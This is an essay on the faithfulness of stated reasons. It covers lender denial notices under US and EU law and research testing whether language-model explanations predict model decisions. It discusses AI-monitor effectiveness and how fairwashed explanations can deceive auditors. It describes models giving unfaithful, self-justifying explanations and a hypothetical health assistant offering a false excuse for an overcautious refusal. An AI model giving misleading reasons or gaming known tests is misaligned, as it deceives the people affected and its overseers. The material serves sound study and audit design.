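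Making reasons easy to check may help more. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which checking an AI's explanation of a passage took as much work as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's decision. People are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. This could be why GPT-4's reasons swayed the Solve reviewers on matters of judgment but not on matters of fact. Reviewers can look up whether a proposal includes a budget but not whether it is original. Palod and colleagues also cite work by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while showing sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

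Some organisations avoid the problem by having one AI system check another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgments by language models checking whether work complied with rules. When given elaborate accounts of how someone had done the work, some models confidently rejected correct work, but the accounts didn't make the models miss errors. An organisation that replaces its human reviewers with AI may therefore miss fewer errors but reject more correct work.

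All of these remedies aim to help people judge whether a recommendation is right, and they can do that without making its reasons more faithful. A two-sided explanation of the health assistant's refusal would compare the danger of a wrong dose with the danger of delay. Reading it might help a reviewer judge the refusal more accurately, even though neither side would mention the word "shot".

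## A refused loan and the duty to give the real reason

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone a loan must by law tell them its actual reasons. The rule seems to ban unfaithful explanations, but how much it achieves depends on what counts as the main reason and who can check that reason.

In an invented case, Marta, a self-employed florist who moved to the United States four years ago, asks a bank for $12,000 to replace her van. Software scores her application and the bank turns her down. In a letter, the bank says the main reason is "length of credit history".

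### What the notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, national origin and several other traits. It also entitles Marta to a statement of reasons, known as an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes and interprets the detailed rules, called Regulation B. Within 30 days of receiving a complete application, the bank has to tell Marta its decision and either give its specific, principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't just write that she scored too low or didn't meet its internal standards.

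CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to list it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The rule therefore puts faithfulness above plausibility, so a health assistant bound by it would have had to list the word "shot" among its reasons.

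But the rule requires very little detail. The bank may write "length of credit history" without saying that Marta's was too short or how long it should have been. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

If a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons must relate to the parts of the record that the officer reviewed. When an application goes to an officer because its score is borderline and the officer refuses it, the notice has to cover both the score and the review. It may be hard to write that notice accurately if officers adopt an AI's reasons as their own, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial seem to have done.

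### Two circulars and their withdrawal

In a traditional scoring system, each factor earns points and the total decides whether the applicant gets the loan. Newer models can combine factors in ways that even the lender can't follow. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that these lenders must still give accurate reasons, that not understanding their own methods is no defence, and that they may not use a model that prevents them from giving accurate reasons. An endnote added that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model. Lenders have to be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible if the model is opaque.

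Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders may not tick a reason on the agency's sample forms if the listed reasons don't fit. In an example summarised by the law firm BH Law PLLC, a model refuses an applicant because of her profession and the lender writes "insufficient projected income". If Marta's bank did that, she might spend a year trying to earn more while the model kept marking her down for being a florist.

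The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. It explained in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, that it would issue guidance only where that guidance was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. It was also cutting back its enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 documents withdrawn that day and advises lawyers on how to keep using them in lawsuits.

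The duty to give accurate reasons remained in force because the circulars had only interpreted it. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three principal changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns notices. The agency no longer explicitly warns lenders with opaque models, but they are still not exempt from the duty.

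One of the 2026 changes could still matter a great deal to Marta. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", which could make a lending practice unlawful if it had a discriminatory effect and no adequate justification, even if the lender meant no harm. The CFPB removed the test and now reads the Act as banning only intentional discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that opponents sued in May 2026 but didn't ask the court to block the change in the meantime, so it took effect in July. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs, reports that another lawsuit followed in October. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing claims based on effects.

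Recent immigrants like Marta tend to have short American credit records. Under the old test, she could have argued that the bank's reliance on length of history hurt people of foreign origin without good cause, even if the bank didn't intend it. Under the amended rule, she would have to show that the bank meant to exclude them. The bank's real reason now matters more to her case, while the CFPB is doing less to uncover it.

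### Two accurate answers

Even if the bank's letter is accurate, a different letter might have been just as accurate, because the commentary lets lenders choose the main reasons in more than one way. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, the factors on which she falls furthest short become the reasons. A lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to one of these.

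Marta gets 20 points for credit use, which reflects how much of her available credit she has borrowed, and 10 for length of history.

| | Marta | Average of those who barely passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 20 | 45 | 25 | 35 | 15 |
| Length of history | 10 | 30 | 20 | 32 | 22 |

Her main problem is credit use when she is compared with people who barely passed, but length of history when she is compared with all applicants. The bank could list both, and then the choice of comparison would change only their order. But if a model has dozens of factors and the bank lists only about four, that choice can determine whether a factor appears at all.

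Both letters would be faithful, since the software scored both factors and Marta did badly on both. The first comparison is probably more useful to her because it shows how she differs from people who only just got a loan. But neither comparison shows what would have changed the decision. Suppose she missed the pass mark by 15 points. She could have made that up by scoring either 35 on credit use or 25 on length of history. On this test the two factors are equally important, but she could pay down a credit card in a few months, while she can only lengthen her credit history by waiting.

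The model in this example adds up points. A more complex model may not, and then even changing one factor at a time can mislead. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either heavy credit use or a short history, and Marta has both. If the bank corrects only one of these and runs the model again, the model still refuses her because of the other. Each factor seems to make no difference, although together they are the whole reason. If the model instead refuses only people who have both problems, correcting either one gets her the loan, so each looks decisive. To tell these models apart, the bank would have to change factors in combination, and 20 factors already make 190 pairs.

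So even a rule that requires the actual reason leaves the lender some choice about which reason to give. This does little harm if the lender settles on one method in advance. But the commentary doesn't expressly forbid a lender from picking whichever comparison gives the least awkward answer for each applicant. Such a lender could mislead people even if every letter was accurate, a little like the officials who searched for a reason to add a citizenship question to the census.

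### What European law adds

In a case about a phone contract, the European Union's highest court came closer to asking what would have changed the decision. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the firm had broken EU data protection law by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court then asked what the firm had to provide.

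According to the press release on the February 2025 ruling, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the firm might tell Marta, "With 15 more points for credit use, you would have passed." This would help her more than the name of a factor, though for the model that refuses people with either problem, no single change would be enough.

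The court also limited what companies can keep secret. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court may also be able to check the information. Two weeks after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial firms to draw attention to the ruling.

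Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect someone and rest on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems for judging people's creditworthiness. The person can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. This could help someone whose loan a human officer refused on an AI's advice. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Unlike Regulation B, Article 86 doesn't expressly require the explanation to be accurate, although a court would presumably expect that.

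Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for those used in lending. The proposed delay covered the provisions that define a high-risk system, but not Article 86 itself. A bank could therefore argue that the Article 86 right has nothing to apply to until those provisions take effect.

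### A simple model that hides the real one

A bank may also want to explain its whole model, for instance to a regulator or a journalist. A common way to do this is to build a much simpler model that makes nearly the same decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a company could abuse this method. They used software to search many simple sets of rules for ones that closely matched an unfair model's decisions but looked fairer. The company could then present one of these as the explanation of its model.

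Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone with heavy credit use. It also refuses 50 women it would have approved if they were men. The bank tells the public only that it refuses people with heavy credit use.

| | Applicants | Refused by the real model | Refused under the stated rule | Decisions that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Women | 500 | 150 | 100 | 90% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 250 | 200 | 95% |

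The stated rule gets 95% of the decisions right and treats men and women alike. Someone who saw only those two facts would probably be reassured.

In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether misleading explanations reassure people. They took a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and showed explanations of it to people who knew the subject. These people trusted the model much more when the explanation left out race and gender and cited respectable factors instead. This early study measured trust in a whole system, so it doesn't show how a defendant would have felt about the model's decision in his own case.

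Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022), in *Washing the Unwashable*, built a detector for this trick that compares how well an explanation matches the model for different groups. In the table, for example, every decision that the stated rule gets wrong concerns a woman. They found that the difference between groups was much larger for deliberately misleading explanations than for honest ones, even when the deceiver knew about the detector. But whoever runs the test needs the model's decisions and each applicant's group. Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions such as home loans, so the bank may never have recorded this information for a van loan.

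A general explanation like this one is harder to use in individual letters. Any of the 50 women would know that she hadn't borrowed heavily, so the bank would need to give her another reason, such as a short credit history. Marta could be one of those women, and her letter would look the same.

### Who can check a notice

Marta can check some of it herself. If the letter cited missed payments and she had never missed one, she could get the mistake corrected, which is one purpose of the notice. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will make this easier. Banks will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state has since adopted rules that also count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services (*Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan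 Servicing and Debt Collection*, PYMNTS, 2026).

But correct data doesn't prove that the stated factor decided the outcome. The bank could test that in seconds by running the same application with one detail changed. For Marta to do the same, she would have to lie on a loan application, which is a crime. She could pay off her card and apply again in six months, but by then her income, her credit history and perhaps the model would have changed as well.

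A government supervisor could require it to. In November 2026 the campaign group Better Markets complained that new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ignores the risk of unexplained refusals. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The audits would probably add more than the guarantee, because the law already entitles most applicants to reasons but gives them no one to check whether those reasons are true.

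Enforcement has been patchy. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a finance company had refused a car buyer credit, saying his "credit references" were insufficient. A federal appeals court sided with the buyer, finding this reason vague or misleading because the company seemed concerned that his credit history was short. More recently, states have done some of the enforcement. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims about its automated lending. The case was mainly about unfair effects on minority and immigrant applicants, but the state also objected to the company's denial notices.

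Applicants can also sue and win punitive damages of up to $10,000 each, on top of compensation for any loss. But a false notice that sounds reasonable gives them no reason to call a lawyer. Fischl could complain that his letter was vague, but Marta's is clear, and she would need the bank's files to find out that it was wrong.

### Blame or grounds for a challenge

Nobody seems to have tested whether a real adverse action notice changes whom people blame. In the experiments about Taylor's job application, an ordinary reason had little effect on how much people blamed the firm, and Marta's letter may not do much to reduce blame of the bank either.

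Which of two accurate reasons the bank gives could have more effect. Marta has some control over her credit use but little over the length of her credit history. Weiner's work suggests that people are harder on those who could have prevented their own troubles. Marta and her family may therefore decide that the refusal was her own fault if the letter cites credit use, but that the bank is unfair to newcomers if it cites length of history. A bank could shift some blame onto its customer by changing the comparison, without writing anything false. Researchers could test this by giving people the same refusal with one reason or the other.

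The notice is useful to Marta even if it has no effect on blame. It commits the bank to a specific claim at the time of the decision, much as the Chenery rule does for a government agency. If the bank later says in court that the real problem was her income, her lawyer can produce the notice.

The duty may also affect decisions before anyone complains. Congress hoped that lenders who had to explain themselves would avoid discriminating, and Mills might have predicted the same. But a lender can discriminate and write down a different reason, and it is less likely to get caught when the main federal agency for consumer lending cuts back its enforcement.

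## Testing whether stated reasons predict what a model does

Marta's bank could check its letter by running her application again with one detail changed. Researchers can test a language model in the same way, but the model usually gives its reason in a paragraph, and someone has to work out what it implies about other cases. One solution is to give the paragraph to an observer and test whether it helps them predict the model's next decision. Models do better on this test than the hint experiments suggest. But the scores are averages, and someone deciding whom to blame is usually judging a single decision.

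### Predicting the next decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 language models, including the leading ones of early 2026. It has four steps:

1. A model reads about a case, such as a patient's age, symptoms and test results. It makes a two-way decision (heart disease or not) and explains it.
2. The researchers choose a similar case that differs in one or two details.
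3. Another model, the predictor, sees the original case, the decision and the new case, and guesses what the first model will decide this time. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model decides the new case, and the researchers count how many guesses were right.

The team took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven collections. Three collections were medical, one covered incomes, one covered bank customers, one covered employees who might quit, and one consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Except in the dilemmas, both cases in a pair came from existing datasets. Some earlier tests instead changed details artificially, which can produce impossible people, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

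A predictor that is already right 95% of the time can improve by only 5 points, so the researchers divide the improvement by the room for it. They call the result normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

Averaged across five predictors, accuracy for GPT-5.2 was 72.5% without explanations and 82.05% with them. Explanations therefore reduced mistakes from 275 to about 180 per 1,000 guesses, a gain of (0.8205 − 0.725) ÷ (1 − 0.725), or about 35%. A gain of 100% would mean that explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative gain would mean that they made it worse.

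Explanations helped predictors guess what each of the 18 models would do. The table shows ten of the models and how often all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
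| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models' explanations scored worst, but above a modest size there was no clear trend. The subject made a bigger difference than model size. The average gain across all models was 42.8% for diabetes cases and 6.0% for the driving dilemmas.

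For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users gave higher gains than the reasoning traces, although traces were more likely to mention a hint in the earlier experiments. Both results can be right because a hint test checks whether the model mentions one influence it might leave out, while a predictor benefits most from a clear statement of the main factors. The traces were also more than five times as long as the explanations, so the useful parts may have been harder to find.

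### A principle that didn't hold

Every predictor guessed wrong after about 7% of the larger models' explanations and up to 15% of the smallest models'. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. That may be a little strong, since the count includes cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanations.

In one example, a self-driving car's brakes fail. It can carry on into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. The men and the women have the same jobs. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on. Its stated reasons were that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into other people, and that a car shouldn't intentionally hit pedestrians when it has an alternative.

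The researchers then swapped the genders, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect the car to stay on course again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices after giving a similar explanation.

GPT-5.2's explanation was a justification, and a respectable one, since many people think it is worse to kill by acting than by failing to act. Someone who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

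However, each model decided each version only once. If GPT-5.2 was effectively tossing a coin, its two choices would differ half the time, whatever the victims' gender. In another dilemma, it wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily. Chance is a less likely explanation because two models switched in the same direction, but only repeated runs could rule it out. Even if the switch was due to chance, the principle GPT-5.2 cited probably didn't determine its choice.

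Randomness in the models' answers doesn't explain most of the shortfall in the scores. The team ran two models repeatedly to calculate how well a perfect predictor, one that always gives the model's most common answer, would do. It would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whose explanations scored about 35%.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000. It gave her job as the main reason and didn't mention her race or marital status. When the researchers described her as Black and divorced instead, the model predicted that she didn't earn more than $50,000.

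Across all the income cases, though, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changing their race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they weigh complicated factors, and aren't trying to hide prejudice. That is plausible, but if race rarely changes a model's decisions, the model has few chances to mislead anyone about its influence. The result is therefore weak evidence about how candid a model would be when race did matter.

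### Borrowed explanations

A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it were unrelated to the model's own reasons. To test this, the team replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. The difference was smaller in the other four families.

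The paper treats this difference as evidence that a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. But explanations from a model that had no part in the decision gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, which seems at least as important. This is presumably because models tend to weigh the same facts in similar ways. Helping people predict a decision is therefore a fairly easy test for an explanation to pass.

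The remaining tenth sometimes matters a lot. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon quit. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only just joined, while Sonnet stressed low pay in a junior job for someone of her age and education. The researchers then gave her a few more years at the company and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got this right when they were given each model's own explanation, and all five got it wrong when the explanations were swapped.

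It is less clear that this advantage comes from introspection. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's, using the same kind of data for both tasks. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the models compared with the original had no such training. A model may explain itself slightly better than another model could simply because its explanations and decisions reflect the same tendencies.

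### Shortcuts for the predictor

The predictors' biases also affect the scores. Without explanations, they predicted too many changes. One predictor, Qwen 3 32B, wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where the decision stayed the same, but in only 20.4% after reading the explanation. Some of the gain may therefore come from explanations making the original decision sound firm, which a confident but false explanation could also do. The two strongest predictors improved by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

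Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that a predictor may barely use the explanation. They studied programs that sort text into categories, such as one that guesses from a biography whether someone is a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. They chose examples so that the program was wrong on half of them. A predictor that ignored the program and always gave the correct answer would therefore match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, predictors given only the task and the category names, with no explanation, matched the program more than 70% of the time. They must have shared at least 40% of its mistakes, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

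Adding explanations made little difference. In the set with the dentists, one method's explanation listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the job being dentist, while another's listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for it. The two methods had the same average score.

The researchers also replaced the category names with numbers, so that predictors would have to rely on the explanations. The "explanation" that then performed best just gave the name back, for example by linking category 0 with "surgeon", and contained no information about how the program worked.

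Mayne and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only the improvement over guesses made without the explanation, which excludes whatever the predictor already knew. But their score can't show whether the predictor improved because it had learned the model's criteria.

Fluent writing alone doesn't seem to make a stated reason useful for predicting what a model does. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that predictors gained very little when a model rewrote the most important piece of evidence as smoother prose, and that plain template sentences helped much more. The qualities that make a reason persuasive to a reviewer may be quite different from those that make it informative.

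### Editing the prompt and reading activations

Karvonen and colleagues also built a system that looks for causes directly. An AI agent finds an odd behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and counts how often the behaviour returns. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, claiming that a random number would fall between 2 and 9 when it could be as high as 11. When the agent renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

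In another case, a real model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. The hypothetical health assistant reacted to "shot" in much the same way. An investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2 in model fees.

The team then used these experiments to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. One tool answers questions about the activations, one describes them in words, and one breaks them down into labelled features. A predictor had to judge whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools made the predictor more accurate than when it read only the conversation.

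The tools usually detected both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the tool that describes activations in words explicitly described the causal link only 0.6% of the time. If engineers used it on the health assistant, they might learn that the assistant had represented guns at the word "shot" and caution at the start of its reply, but they would still have to guess whether one led to the other.

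Similar tools have helped researchers find secrets deliberately trained into a model. Such secrets stand out because nothing in the prompt explains them, whereas the prompt often contains the cause of an ordinary decision. Karvonen and colleagues also allowed the tools only to read activations. Changing the activations and observing the effect might reveal more, but that would be close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict.

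### Editing the trace

Investigators can also alter a model's written reasoning. Suppose a model writes that Saturn has the shortest day because it is the most flattened planet. Investigators could cut the reasoning off before that sentence and ask for an answer immediately, or change the sentence to name Jupiter. If the model still picks Saturn, the argument probably had little effect on its answer.

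*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measures this dependence in several ways, including masking part of the text so that the answer can't draw on it. The researchers tested the measures on two models, already having an independent indication of which was more faithful. The models scored differently on every measure, but one of the masking measures ranked them in the wrong order.

A more basic limitation of trace editing is that it can't reveal why the model wrote the trace. If a professor's hint led the model to look for arguments in Saturn's favour, changing the sentence about flattening might well change the answer. The trace would then pass the test even though it didn't mention the professor.

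### Catching misbehaviour

Developers often care more about getting a warning than a complete explanation. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A common measure is how much misbehaviour another model catches when it reads an agent's actions, its reasoning trace or both.

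In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties monitors depend on are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. In the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. OpenAI's researchers had reached a similar view of reasoning traces a month earlier.

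Even a good monitor's flag can leave doubt about whether an agent misbehaved in a particular session. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 sessions, and a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will flag 90 sessions with misbehavior and 495 without, so about 85% of flagged sessions will involve no misbehavior. A monitor may also miss a false excuse for an ordinary decision, such as the health assistant's refusal, which would probably look like caution.

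### Why the measures disagree

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two measures of faithfulness to the same explanations of answers to common-sense questions. On average across four models, the measures disagreed on 48% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

No agreed standard can show which measure is right. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that nobody has a true record of a model's reasoning to compare with, so every measure is a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility and usefulness, and concludes that no single measure suits every purpose.

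The health assistant's false excuse about missing records, for example, could pass some audits and fail others.

| Audit | What the investigator does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, easy version | Changes the father's age but leaves "shot" in | The assistant refuses again, as the excuse implies, so it looks faithful |
| Prediction, harder version | Attaches the father's records | The assistant still refuses, so the excuse looks false |
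| Trace editing | Deletes a remark about records from the trace | The assistant still refuses, so the remark looks irrelevant |
| Reading activations | Looks for concepts at the word "shot" | Signs of guns and of caution, with no stated link |
| Monitoring | Searches the trace for misbehaviour | Nothing to report |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each investigator chose to change. Even within a single method, the assistant passes the easy version of the test but fails the harder one. An audit score is hard to interpret without a list of the changes behind it.

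### How much credit a model deserves

Two position papers from 2026 urge caution about crediting language models with explanations. Wang, writing in May about models that explain human choices, distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A system that predicted well and attached a persuasive story to each prediction would deserve credit for the first two. It would deserve credit for an explanation only if its account did better than a made-up story could.

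The borrowed explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues are a good version of that storyteller. The models' own explanations beat them by about 2 to 4 percentage points. By Wang's standard, the models have earned some credit for explaining themselves, but much less than the headline gain of 35% suggests.

Wang also wants researchers to specify in advance what an explanation is supposed to get right. Otherwise a rationale that mentions loss aversion, attention and social norms can be counted as correct whichever of them turns out to matter. Mayne and colleagues asked models to list any number of relevant factors, so some explanations may have avoided error by covering everything. An assistant that blamed the missing records, the wording of the question, company policy and the late hour would also be hard to prove wrong.

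Mayne and colleagues argue that people shouldn't discard models' explanations just because they are imperfect. Anyone can read the explanations, and users can ask follow-up questions, which they can't do with a chart of activations. This is a fair point, and a regulator deciding which factors to test first could reasonably start with the ones in the model's explanations.

Herrewijnen and colleagues, writing in July, are more sceptical that a model's explanations are faithful, but they are more hopeful that people can use them. They doubt that a model has access to the process that produced its answer, and note that asking it to explain may change the answer. They suggest that people treat the explanation as an argument to weigh. For example, a doctor could read the evidence for and against a diagnosis and decide for herself.

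Yet they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which is hard to reconcile with this advice, since the doctor can check an argument regardless of why the model produced it. The warning does apply to an excuse, because the reader has to take the model's word for it.

### One contested decision

A model's average score can be very different from its score on the kind of case in dispute. Gemma 3 12B had an overall gain of 33.7%, close to that of GPT-5.2, but its gain on the driving dilemmas was −30.4%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations. A company could truthfully advertise the overall figure, but it would not help someone disputing a decision like those in the driving dilemmas.

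Misleading reasons can also be more or less common among disputed decisions than among all decisions. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gives a misleading reason for 7% of them, or 700. If people dispute 2% of the decisions with accurate reasons and 10% of those with misleading ones, they will dispute 186 and 70 decisions respectively, so 27% of disputes will involve a misleading reason. But if misleading reasons are more reassuring, people might dispute only 1% of the decisions that have them, and the share falls to about 4%. An auditor who knows only the 7% rate can't tell which share is closer to the truth.

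It is usually better to test the disputed decision itself. An investigator with the original prompt could run it 30 times, then another 30 times with one detail changed, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the code. If the number of runs giving a particular answer fell from 26 to 1, there would be little doubt that the detail matters. But this only shows what the model tends to do, and the original answer may have been an exception. Two details may also matter only in combination, as with Marta's credit use and short history.

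### What an audit should report

Deciding whether an excuse should reduce blame requires the two rates from the earlier probability example: how often the system gives the excuse when it is true, and how often it gives it when it is false. Faithfulness audits rarely report both rates, but for many excuses they could.

Suppose an auditor collects 200 requests that the health assistant refused and reruns each one with the patient's records attached. The assistant now answers 80 of them, so the missing records did matter in those cases, but it still refuses the other 120. The auditor then counts how often the assistant had cited missing records as its reason in each group.

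| | Records mattered (80) | Records didn't matter (120) | Share of these excuses that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative excuse | 72 (90%) | 36 (30%) | 72 of 108, or 67% |
| Worthless excuse | 72 (90%) | 108 (90%) | 72 of 180, or 40% |

In the second row, the excuse is true 40% of the time. The records mattered in the same share of all 200 refusals, so the daughter would have learned nothing from hearing the excuse.

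The 200 refusals should resemble hers: urgent medical questions from worried relatives, in everyday language. A sample of polite questions about vitamins could give a very different result. The sample also has to be large enough. If an excuse were false 5% of the time, 60 tests would still find no false excuses about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05). At the prices Karvonen and colleagues report, investigating all 200 refusals would cost $200 to $400 in model fees, and staff would also have to check the results.

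These tests are possible only if the company logs the exact prompt (including any hidden instructions), the model's version and settings, the documents it had access to, and its full output. The company must also keep the old model available, because a newer version may treat the word "shot" differently. UK AISI counts understanding what happened after an incident as part of oversight, and without the original model that is largely guesswork.

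Finally, the developer shouldn't be able to predict the tests. A system trained on a known test may learn only to pass it, just as a fairwashed explanation can match a model on the cases people are likely to check. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on more general questions. Familiar data is also a problem. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in four of its explanations that the diabetes cases came from a well-known public dataset. An auditor would do better to draw new cases from the company's own logs and choose the changes after the developer has handed over the model.
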